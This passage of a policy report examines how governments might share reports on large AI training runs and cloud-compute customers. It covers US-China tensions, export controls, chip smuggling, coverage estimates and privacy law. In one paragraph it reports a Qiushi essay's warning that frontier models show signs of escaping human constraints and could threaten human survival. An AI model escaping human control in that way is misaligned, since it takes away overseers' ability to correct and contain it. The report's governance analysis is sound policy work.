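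The line between civilian and military use is less clear for data centres than for reactors because a military institute can rent chips from an ordinary cloud company. The coded identifiers suggested earlier could cover these rentals, but China and the United States would each have to trust that the other had not passed off a commercial developer's largest run as military.

### Letting reviewers in and records out

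Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Shanghai company would therefore need approval before answering a letter from the US Commerce Department. The same article lets the authorities handle such requests under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so a report could be lawful if it went first to a Chinese ministry and then to an international agency. Data that China classifies as "important" must also pass a security assessment before it leaves the country.

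China's banking law offers a possible model for deciding which compute records could go abroad. Under the revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, in force since January 2025, a Chinese bank may not hand over customer records if a foreign government demands them directly, without reciprocity or China's agreement, and it must tell its regulator about the demand. But the bank may give a foreign supervisor summary information about its compliance after notifying the Chinese authorities. Under a similar compute standard, providers could report chip-hours and dates abroad but keep ownership documents in China unless a Chinese authority agreed to release them.

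Reviewers would want to see some of those documents, and a dispute over company audits suggests that China can allow this under pressure. For years China refused to let the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges, and the two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors then spent about two months examining files in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had full access. Chinese securities law still bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China directly.

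The case is encouraging because the inspectors chose which files to read. It also depended on threatening something Chinese companies badly wanted. The obvious equivalent for compute is access to American chips, but the United States already withholds the best ones, and China is buying few of the ones it can get. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

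### China's own proposals

China says it wants global AI rules, but its official texts describe a different kind of system from the one discussed here. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, gives the United Nations a central role and calls for common computing standards, risk-based management of AI and sharing information about threats. Threat sharing is the closest the plan comes to a reporting scheme, and it does not appear to propose customer checks by cloud companies or a register of training runs.

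China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization alongside that plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry describes an independent body for cooperation and governance and mentions no power to collect reports or carry out inspections. More countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

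The membership of China's new AI governance body could matter more than its mandate. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia and Brazil among the founders. Indonesia and Brazil are also among the five countries that the US remote-access rule singled out for extra licensing. If the body ever wrote its own customer check, these two governments might have to decide which version their data centres should follow.

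In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some related to models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, so the Chinese government accepts that a state may need to know who receives powerful AI. But the controls could complicate a common standard. If the design of a cluster became a controlled technology, a provider might need a licence before explaining the cluster to a foreign reviewer.

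The strongest Chinese statement on the dangers came on 16 November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could come to threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) cautions in *Trump on superintelligence* that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

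Parts of the essay could almost be an argument for common reporting rules. Qing Yuan complains that countries have no basis for recognising one another's algorithm audits, data-transfer rules or risk categories. The essay gives the example of software flaws, which governments have different thresholds for reporting. In 2026 these differences delayed the response to flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries.

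The proposed remedy is much more cautious. The essay rejects a single regulatory template, exclusive "small circles" of countries and unilateral export controls. Cooperation would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Reports on frontier training runs would presumably come near the end.

### A check that China cannot join

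China cannot join a common standard that screens customers for Chinese ownership. The test in the US remote-access rule is whether a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another restricted country. A Shanghai cloud company that applied this test at home would have to treat nearly all its customers as suspects. Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) also forbids any organisation or individual to implement or help implement another country's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations.

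On 17 November China's commerce ministry responded to the rule by accusing the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal business between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, on the day Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

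FATF avoided this conflict because the sanctions in its standard are those of the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. A Chinese bank can therefore follow FATF's Recommendations without enforcing an American list. But Egan and Heim's high-risk profile for compute customers relies partly on American lists.

If each country's own law decided which customers providers must refuse, as suggested earlier for Ireland and Japan, no Chinese company would have to enforce an American list, which would remove the worst part of the problem. Better ownership records would still make it easier for others to refuse Chinese customers, and Beijing could object to that. But the US rule already makes data centres abroad collect these records, so China would lose little more by agreeing to a common format.

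Reports about clusters inside China could harm it much more. The common form described earlier includes the type and number of chips. The United States has barred sales of Nvidia's H100 to China since 2022, so a provider that reported 10,000 H100s in Shanghai would in effect be admitting that somebody had smuggled them. American officials could use the report to look for the supplier. The provider would therefore leave the chips out, and its government might well prefer that.

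If the form gave only the total in FLOP, reviewers could not tell whether a cluster had 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or 25,000 domestic chips at 40 per cent of that speed, and they could not compare the figure with purchase records. The alternative is to report the chips truthfully under a promise that nobody will use the report to enforce export controls.

### Ways around the conflict

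The most direct solution is to separate safety reporting from export control, with different officials, records and rules on use. An agency would receive the size and timing of large runs from every member, including the United States, and could not pass the reports to anyone who issues export licences. The United States and China have so far moved in the other direction. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their first AI dialogue this year took place within their trade negotiations. AsiaOne reported that Bessent, who speaks for the American side on AI safety, also said after the Shenzhen meeting that remote access "has been curtailed".

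China, too, links the AI dialogue to US restrictions on Chinese AI. In October, after the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, China's commerce ministry demanded that it lift the restrictions and "make good use" of the dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found that China likewise seemed to treat the 2024 talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, while the American side concentrated on security and managing risk. An agreement that kept safety reports separate from other disputes would require China to give up a bargaining chip and the United States to give up a source of evidence.

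Reciprocal reporting would require less trust. Allison and Triolo, who want developers to report to their own governments, would begin with like-minded countries and then work out how to include China. They think Beijing is more likely to accept a multilateral check than one from Washington, though they expect even that to be difficult. But if allies write the standard among themselves first, China will be asked to sign a finished text, an approach the *Qiushi* essay objects to.

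Under a 2009 agreement, China and Russia already notify each other of planned ballistic missile launches, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. A notice about a training run could be just as simple. It could state that a commercial developer will start a run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the first week of March and expects to finish in June, without giving the customer's name or the chip type. Each government would check the other's notices against its own intelligence, as Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to do under their much stricter draft. A run of that size needs a cluster too large to hide easily, so a government that failed to report one would risk being caught.

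The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun a narrow exchange on AI, though not about compute. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

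The channel will need trusted officials and agreed formats anyway, so it could later carry notices of large training runs. It would not verify customers or stop a developer from splitting an order among several countries, but it would at least get both governments used to sharing accurate information about frontier AI before anything goes wrong. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials also see an advantage for Washington, because the talks give it insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That public view gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

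### What the United States would have to accept

The United States would first have to report its own training runs, and no federal law now requires American cloud companies to do so. Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring that Chinese officials be told, directly or through an agency, when American companies planned to train their largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably object that the start date and size of a run are commercial secrets. The missile-style notice would limit the damage by leaving out the company's name, but so few companies can do such runs that a competitor could often guess it.

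Reviews would have to apply to both countries as well. If foreign experts can read customer files in Shanghai, other foreign experts will expect to read them in Virginia. Neither government would need to admit the other's officials. Reviewers from countries such as Singapore or Brazil could visit both, if the United States and China each had some say in choosing them. Washington would also have to drop the assumption, built into the remote-access rule, that it can assess other countries without being assessed itself.

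A promise not to use safety reports for export enforcement would be politically harder. If a Chinese report showed that a company had obtained 10,000 restricted chips, the Commerce Department would have to ignore the report and build any case from other evidence. Members of Congress would call this an amnesty for smugglers, and they would be partly right. The argument for the promise is that the report would not be submitted without it, so the department would not lose any evidence it would otherwise have had.

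Trump's position points towards a bilateral agreement. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as quoted by jacquesthibs. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither leader is on record as discussing compute providers. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

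The United States might also have to offer Chinese companies some compute. The remote-access rule allows this because officials decide licence applications case by case. They could approve a rental above the limit if the customer disclosed its owners, reported its training runs and accepted monitoring by the provider. Egan and Heim argue against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers on similar grounds. Such a licence would give a Chinese company a reason to be honest about who it is. It would also let some Chinese developers train large models on American chips, which the rule exists to prevent.

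## What stays uncovered when countries do not join

If China stays out, other countries could still adopt common rules, or the United States could act alone. How much of the world's AI compute either approach would miss depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip numbers from customs records, sales data and company accounts. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries.

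American companies also own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25 per cent and Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent.

The table uses these figures to show coverage for three possible groups of member countries, assuming that members fully enforce the rules and that developers with their own clusters report too.

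| Members | If rules cover all chips in member countries | If rules cover all chips that members' companies own, anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | At least 71% |
| United States and allies | 72–90% | 71–95% |
| United States, allies and China | 82–100% | 76–100% |

The ranges depend on which allies join. If countries with half of the remaining 18 per cent joined, coverage by location would be 81 per cent without China and 91 per cent with it. The EU would add little, since MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts its share below 5 per cent. The coverage in the second column would be harder to achieve, because national law would have to apply to American companies' operations abroad. The 2024 US proposal would not have covered their foreign subsidiaries.

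Other measures give China a larger share. When Epoch AI counted known clusters in May 2025, China had 15 per cent and the United States about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers could verify. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre electrical capacity and the United States 56, out of about 111 worldwide. That would give China 22 per cent, but the figure includes data centres full of ordinary servers.

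Even an accurate percentage can be misleading, because a system that covered 99 per cent of the world's AI chips could still miss a frontier training run. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is as much compute as one H100 provides. One per cent of that is 200,000, enough for six simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The size of the largest cluster outside the system therefore matters more than the total amount of compute outside it.

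### Who uses the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, points out that a cluster's location doesn't settle who uses it, because many clusters are available remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything that Chinese users can reach:

| How Chinese users get the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Who could check the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | The host country, or the provider's home country |
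| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | China |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | China, if the owner admits to having the chips |

The total is about 2.8 million, or 14 per cent of the world's compute. China's share is thus about 5 per cent by ownership, 10 per cent by location and 14 per cent by use. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, was also 2.8 million, though its author warned that both estimates could be wrong.

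The figure for rented compute is the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of reported deals, and the upper one is nearly all the compute that was available to rent after subtracting what the leading American developers use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one if the reports are accurate.

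Rented compute is also the easiest part of the total for a coalition without China to reach. Coalition members could require checks on more than a third of the compute that Chinese companies use, because that share is in other countries' data centres.

### Chinese customers in other countries' data centres

Until the US remote-access rule of November 2026, these rentals were generally legal. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in South-east Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud company.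 In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) identified the company as Datasection.

ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, INF Tech's chips could therefore perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks, and Tencent's could perform 10²⁶ in 78 days. A common reporting rule would have covered both if the customers used the chips for single training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delay. That is hard to reconcile with what Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did. Delay is a much more serious problem between chips working on the same run than between an engineer in Hangzhou and a cluster in Johor.

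Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that three governments are investigating, was a much larger provider. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money, secured by its Malaysian business. The three ownership tests described earlier might not reveal a lender with that much influence, so a common check should also cover who finances a provider or a large customer.

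Chinese companies expected this route to narrow. On 12 November 2026, four days before the US government announced its rule, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) reported that some had contacted foreign data centres about reserving Nvidia chips. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed this, and smaller AI labs were considering it. The report relies on three unnamed people and gives no chip numbers, but it suggests that announcing a rule well in advance gives customers time to sign contracts before it takes effect.

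### Gaps that need different remedies

A country that stays outside the system leaves the most obvious gap, and diplomacy or pressure might close it. The other gaps would remain even if many more governments joined.

Some members may not enforce the rules. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and in October 2026 it intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Yet Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and most of those shipments may predate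 the permit rule. But the $3.2 billion difference is about 260 times the value of the intercepted servers. Peer reviewers could compare import and export records in the same way to decide which countries to visit first.

Small providers can escape notice even in a country that enforces its rules. Ho (2026), in *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers*, reports that intermediaries had become the second-largest group of buyers in South-east Asia. A supervisor may not know that such a company exists until it has thousands of chips, so the remedy has to start with the seller. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Grunewald calculates that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller who asked where the servers would be installed and how much power the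 building had should have noticed the problem.

Customer checks do little about chips that traders divert through third countries, because a provider with smuggled chips won't report them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first scales up the alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000, by assuming that journalists and investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade. The second is based on how many black-market sellers operate in China and how much each sells.

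Public records capture little of this trade. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in all. Individual allegations are also hard to settle. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the company's chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. A chip registry and repeated physical counts would help more here than better customer forms.

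Chips made in China leave a gap that no outside government can close, because only China could require reports on training runs that use them. The gap is limited for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. But Chinese chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s would be enough for 27 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each if they performed as specified, which ChinaTalk doubts.

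### Does the activity simply move?

Critics of a partial system argue that customers will take their business to countries outside it, leaving members with the costs and no more information. Tax authorities have tested this argument twice.

In 2009 the G20 pressed tax havens to sign treaties under which they would give foreign tax authorities bank information on request. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, 2014) found that after a haven signed a treaty with a country, that country's residents held about 11 per cent less in the haven's banks. They seem to have moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their country rather than bringing it home, so the least cooperative havens gained deposits.

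The OECD's later standard for automatic exchange of account information did better. The Paris-based EU Tax Observatory estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen by a factor of about three in ten years. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found in 2020 that deposits in offshore centres fell by more than a tenth, but they also found signs that part of the money moved to the United States, which had not joined. Wider membership may not explain the whole improvement, since automatic reports are also harder to avoid than reports on request.

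Compute is harder to move than money because a data centre can't take on another 32,500 H100s' worth of work unless it has the chips. Whether a customer can move to a provider in a country that has not joined therefore depends on several practical conditions.

Spare capacity outside the system makes leaving easier, and some is planned. Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore, plans to have up to 580 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, compared with about 80 megawatts committed in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the figure used earlier, that would power about 580,000 H100-equivalents. If Malaysia stayed out of a common system, this one company could host many frontier runs. But most of the plan consists of letters of intent, and the data centers can't run without chips. On 1 December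 2026, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in the region about a temporary suspension of shipments.

Larger runs are also harder to move outside the system, so a rule with a high threshold is harder to escape by moving than one with a low threshold. Suppose countries outside the system have 1.8 million H100-equivalents, half of the 18 per cent that is in neither the United States nor China, and that 5 per cent of these, or 90,000 chips, are available to rent. A customer who needs 3,250 chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably find them at several sites. A customer who needs ten times as many would have to find more than a third of all the available chips in one place, or train across several sites and accept the delays.

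Long contracts slow customers' movement between providers inside and outside the system. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-east Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Such a contract makes it hard to leave a provider inside the system when the rules change, and gives customers of outside providers little reason to come back. Big clusters also need spare parts and technical support. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and that outsiders don't know how well other engineers can repair them.

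The displacement argument is fairly strong for runs near 10²⁵ FLOP and weak, for now, for the largest ones. It would become stronger if chips became plentiful in countries outside the system. Customers may also move to places where governments can see more of what they do. Tan argues that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States, where the government has more power to collect intelligence.

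### Offering chips or withholding them

Governments outside the system are more likely to join if they gain something. The doubled chip quota in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was a weak offer because, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out, a country that earned it still had no way to move up to the group without quotas. The country would also have had to pay for the extra chips. Another 50,000 H100s would have cost around $1.6 billion, at the price of about $31,000 a chip implied by Scher and colleagues' figures.

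That kind of offer suits a country such as Malaysia, which has investors ready to pay and mainly needs licences. A poorer country with no large data centres gains nothing from a higher quota and might prefer computing time for its universities and hospitals. Renting a thousand H100s for a year would cost about $17.5 million at $2 per chip per hour, which a group of rich countries could easily afford. In return, the country would adopt the customer check before its first large cluster opened, when no local company had a reason to oppose it.

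Pressure through chip supply works faster than negotiation over benefits. Within two weeks of the US remote-access rule taking effect, Malaysia announced its notice about blacklisted firms and Nvidia warned its partners about shipments.

However, pressure from a supplier weakens if countries can buy chips elsewhere. Tan describes a concern that costly American checks will push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Chinese companies can't offer many yet because they are short of chips themselves. If they could in five years, a country that had adopted customer checks only under threat could drop them, while one that had gained investment by adopting them would have a reason to keep them.

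The benefit and the threats can work together if the same review of a country's customer checks determines both. Countries that already host large clusters would need to be offered the benefit first, because their governments have to explain to investors why new rules are worth the cost. Threats make more sense against a country that promises to enforce the rules and then doesn't.

### When partial coverage is worth having

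Partial coverage is most useful to a government that wants to know about frontier development in general. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the compute, so even a law that applied only there could reveal most large training runs. Adding a few countries with big data centres, such as Japan and Malaysia, would probably help more than adding many countries with none.

A system that some countries haven't joined is less useful for keeping compute from a particular customer, who needs only one willing provider. While China stays out, members also can't rule out a cluster outside the system large enough to train a dangerous model, so they can't guarantee that nobody is secretly training one. They could still make a hidden run slower and more expensive by leaving its developer with fewer chips to choose from.

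A partial system would also give governments better information about who rents compute. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would answer. King's highest estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent is 13 times the lowest. Much of that compute belongs to American companies, so the US government could narrow the range considerably by requiring them to report their large customers, without waiting for any other country to join.

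## Privacy and human rights when customer data crosses borders

When a government makes cloud companies report their large customers, it also learns about the people behind them. A customer file can contain directors' home addresses and dates of birth, and under a common standard a provider, regulator or international agency in another country might receive a copy. The safety of the people named in it would then depend partly on that country's police, courts and computer security.

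### The people in the files

A common standard with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect few people. If 300 customers worldwide reached the threshold and each customer's file named 20 directors, senior managers and owners, the files would cover 6,000 people, many of whom already appear in public company registers. Some would still have reason to worry. For example, an engineer who fled a repressive government and now sits on the board of a Dublin AI company may not want that government to learn where she lives.

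Records of how staff use the account could reveal even more. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), the 2024 US proposal would have required providers to record the internet addresses from which foreign customers managed their accounts, with the date and time of each visit. An internet address often shows roughly where someone is, so the log might show when the engineer travelled and to which city.

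A lower threshold or a wider definition would cover people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The i2Coalition argued that the 2024 wording could cover every blog-hosting platform, so anyone starting a blog would have to prove their identity. There were nearly 200 million live websites at the time, whereas the Commerce Department had assumed that each provider would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. Unless the department narrowed the definition in a final rule, providers would have held identity records on journalists, protest organisers and small charities. *Cloud and Government Access*, a chapter for humanitarian organisations, warns that governments may want aid groups' data for counter-terrorism and criminal cases, and that some laws can force cloud providers to disclose it.

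### From a provider's file to a foreign police force

Suppose the engineer's company also rents chips in a second country, and the provider there relies on the Irish customer check. That provider would then hold a copy of the Irish file, which its own government can demand under local law without asking Ireland. The government she fled might also ask Ireland for the file, saying it was following up an alert about a split training run. A regulator that received the file for AI oversight could pass it to its country's intelligence service.

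SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, kept copies of its messages at a centre in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed those copies, which included European bank data, to trace terrorists' money. The public learned of this from newspapers in 2006.

Since 2018, the CLOUD Act has allowed US courts to order a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls in another country. Congress passed the Act while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that the Act also encourages providers to find out who their customers are, possibly reducing users' privacy.

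No public case appears to involve the records of a customer who rented AI chips, and the closest known case concerns email. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the government's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The verdict cited a record linking an internet address at a particular minute to his newspaper's office. The access log in the 2024 US proposal would have contained the same kind of information.

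### How governments and banks have used similar records

The other precedents come from banking, policing and tax. They are only analogies, but they involve the same kinds of records and many of the same governments.

Serbia is probably the closest precedent from banking. In July 2020 its anti-money-laundering office used powers meant for terrorist financing to ask banks for the transactions of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human-rights groups. UN experts accused Serbia of misusing the law. That December, after a poor evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), Türkiye passed a law that let its interior minister suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. FATF had not asked for either measure, but both governments could point to its standards. In 2023 FATF rewrote its recommendation on charities to call for focused and proportionate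 measures.

Interpol circulates police requests among 196 countries. It forbids political use of its notices but sometimes fails to catch such use in time. Morocco arrested the Uyghur activist Idris Hasan in July 2021 on a notice China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice within weeks, but Morocco held him until February 2025.

Tax authorities have had more trouble with security and accuracy than with political misuse. In 2019 a hacker stole the records of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, reportedly including data that other countries had sent under the automatic exchange of account information. The same year, the US Government Accountability Office found that missing or incorrect taxpayer numbers made it hard for American officials to match foreign banks' reports to the right people. A compute agency would have similar trouble linking the subsidiaries of one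 company.

Cautious companies can also do harm without a government order. HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014. The mosque later learned that World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to screen customers, listed it under terrorism. Thomson Reuters, which owned the database, apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages. In a survey that year by the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. The trouble was mostly delays, but about 6 per cent had lost an account.

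Some plans for compute would carry the same risks. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that cloud providers log all access and usage under each user's identity and check users against global watchlists. If one government could add a name to such a list, providers everywhere might refuse that person, and few would pay to find out whether the entry was fair.

### What European law allows

Human-rights law lets governments interfere with privacy within limits. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the interference must have a basis in law, serve a genuine public aim, go no further than necessary and be proportionate to the benefit. The European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, but China has signed and not ratified it.

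In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice used the Charter of Fundamental Rights to strike down a directive's requirement that member states let any member of the public look up who owned a company. The court reasoned that strangers could use the register to build a picture of an owner's wealth and investments, and then keep or spread it. Authorities and banks kept their access, and the court accepted that journalists and groups working against money laundering could have a legitimate interest in the information.

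By the same reasoning, a law requiring a cloud company to identify the owners of a customer placing a $140 million order would probably survive a legal challenge, but a public register of those owners would not. An international agency would need a reason for each kind of personal detail it received, and one that only adds up chip-hours would struggle to justify receiving a director's date of birth.

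EU data-protection law covers information about people, so a company's chip-hours are largely outside it, while a director's name and address are inside. When the Irish provider sends those abroad, the legal route depends on who receives them:

| Recipient | Usual legal route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider in Osaka | The European Commission's 2019 decision that Japan's protection is adequate | Limits on passing the data to a third country |
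| Provider in Virginia | The EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, if the provider has joined | Repeated court challenges |
| Provider in Johor | Standard contract clauses approved by the Commission | The Irish provider must assess whether Malaysian surveillance law undermines the clauses |
| US Commerce Department | An agreement between governments | None exists for compute |

When the Court of Justice rejected the two earlier EU–US arrangements, it objected to both the extent of American surveillance and the lack of an effective remedy for Europeans. A lower EU court upheld the current framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

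The last row matters most for reporting. Under EU law, a foreign authority's order to send personal data abroad must normally rest on an international agreement, although exceptions can apply. A treaty on compute could provide that basis, but the Court of Justice can review treaties. In 2017 it blocked a draft agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada, partly because Canada would have kept data on all passengers after they left, even those who posed no risk.

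Disputes over bank data suggest that a narrower transfer might be lawful. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Switzerland's decision to give American tax officials a UBS client's details, partly because the details were purely financial. Belgium's data-protection authority, by contrast, ruled in 2023 against sending the United States the account details of Belgians who were also American citizens. A court annulled that decision, but the authority found violations again in 2025.

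### The dispute over the 2024 US proposal

Critics of the Commerce Department's proposal thought it would collect too much information about too many people. ITIF expected customers to send scans of identity documents, which hackers would try to steal. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that governments would order providers to hand over the stored data, and that civil society groups and marginalised people could suffer. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also raised a concern about free speech online.

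The i2Coalition expected identity checks to do the most harm under repressive governments, where people rely on virtual private networks and other services that hide who they are. Its members had a financial reason to object, since they would have had to pay for the checks. But a dissident who cannot safely show a passport would have lost access whatever the checks cost.

American privacy law was another obstacle. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, explain that a 1986 statute bars companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process, the customer's consent or another narrow exception. The proposal would have required such disclosures within 15 days. Salgado, a former Google director, and Litt, once the top lawyer for US intelligence agencies, argue that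 neither a regulation nor a presidential order can override the statute. Providers might get around the problem by requiring consent in every large contract, though customers with nowhere else to rent would hardly be consenting freely. An Act of Congress would be a sounder basis for the disclosures.

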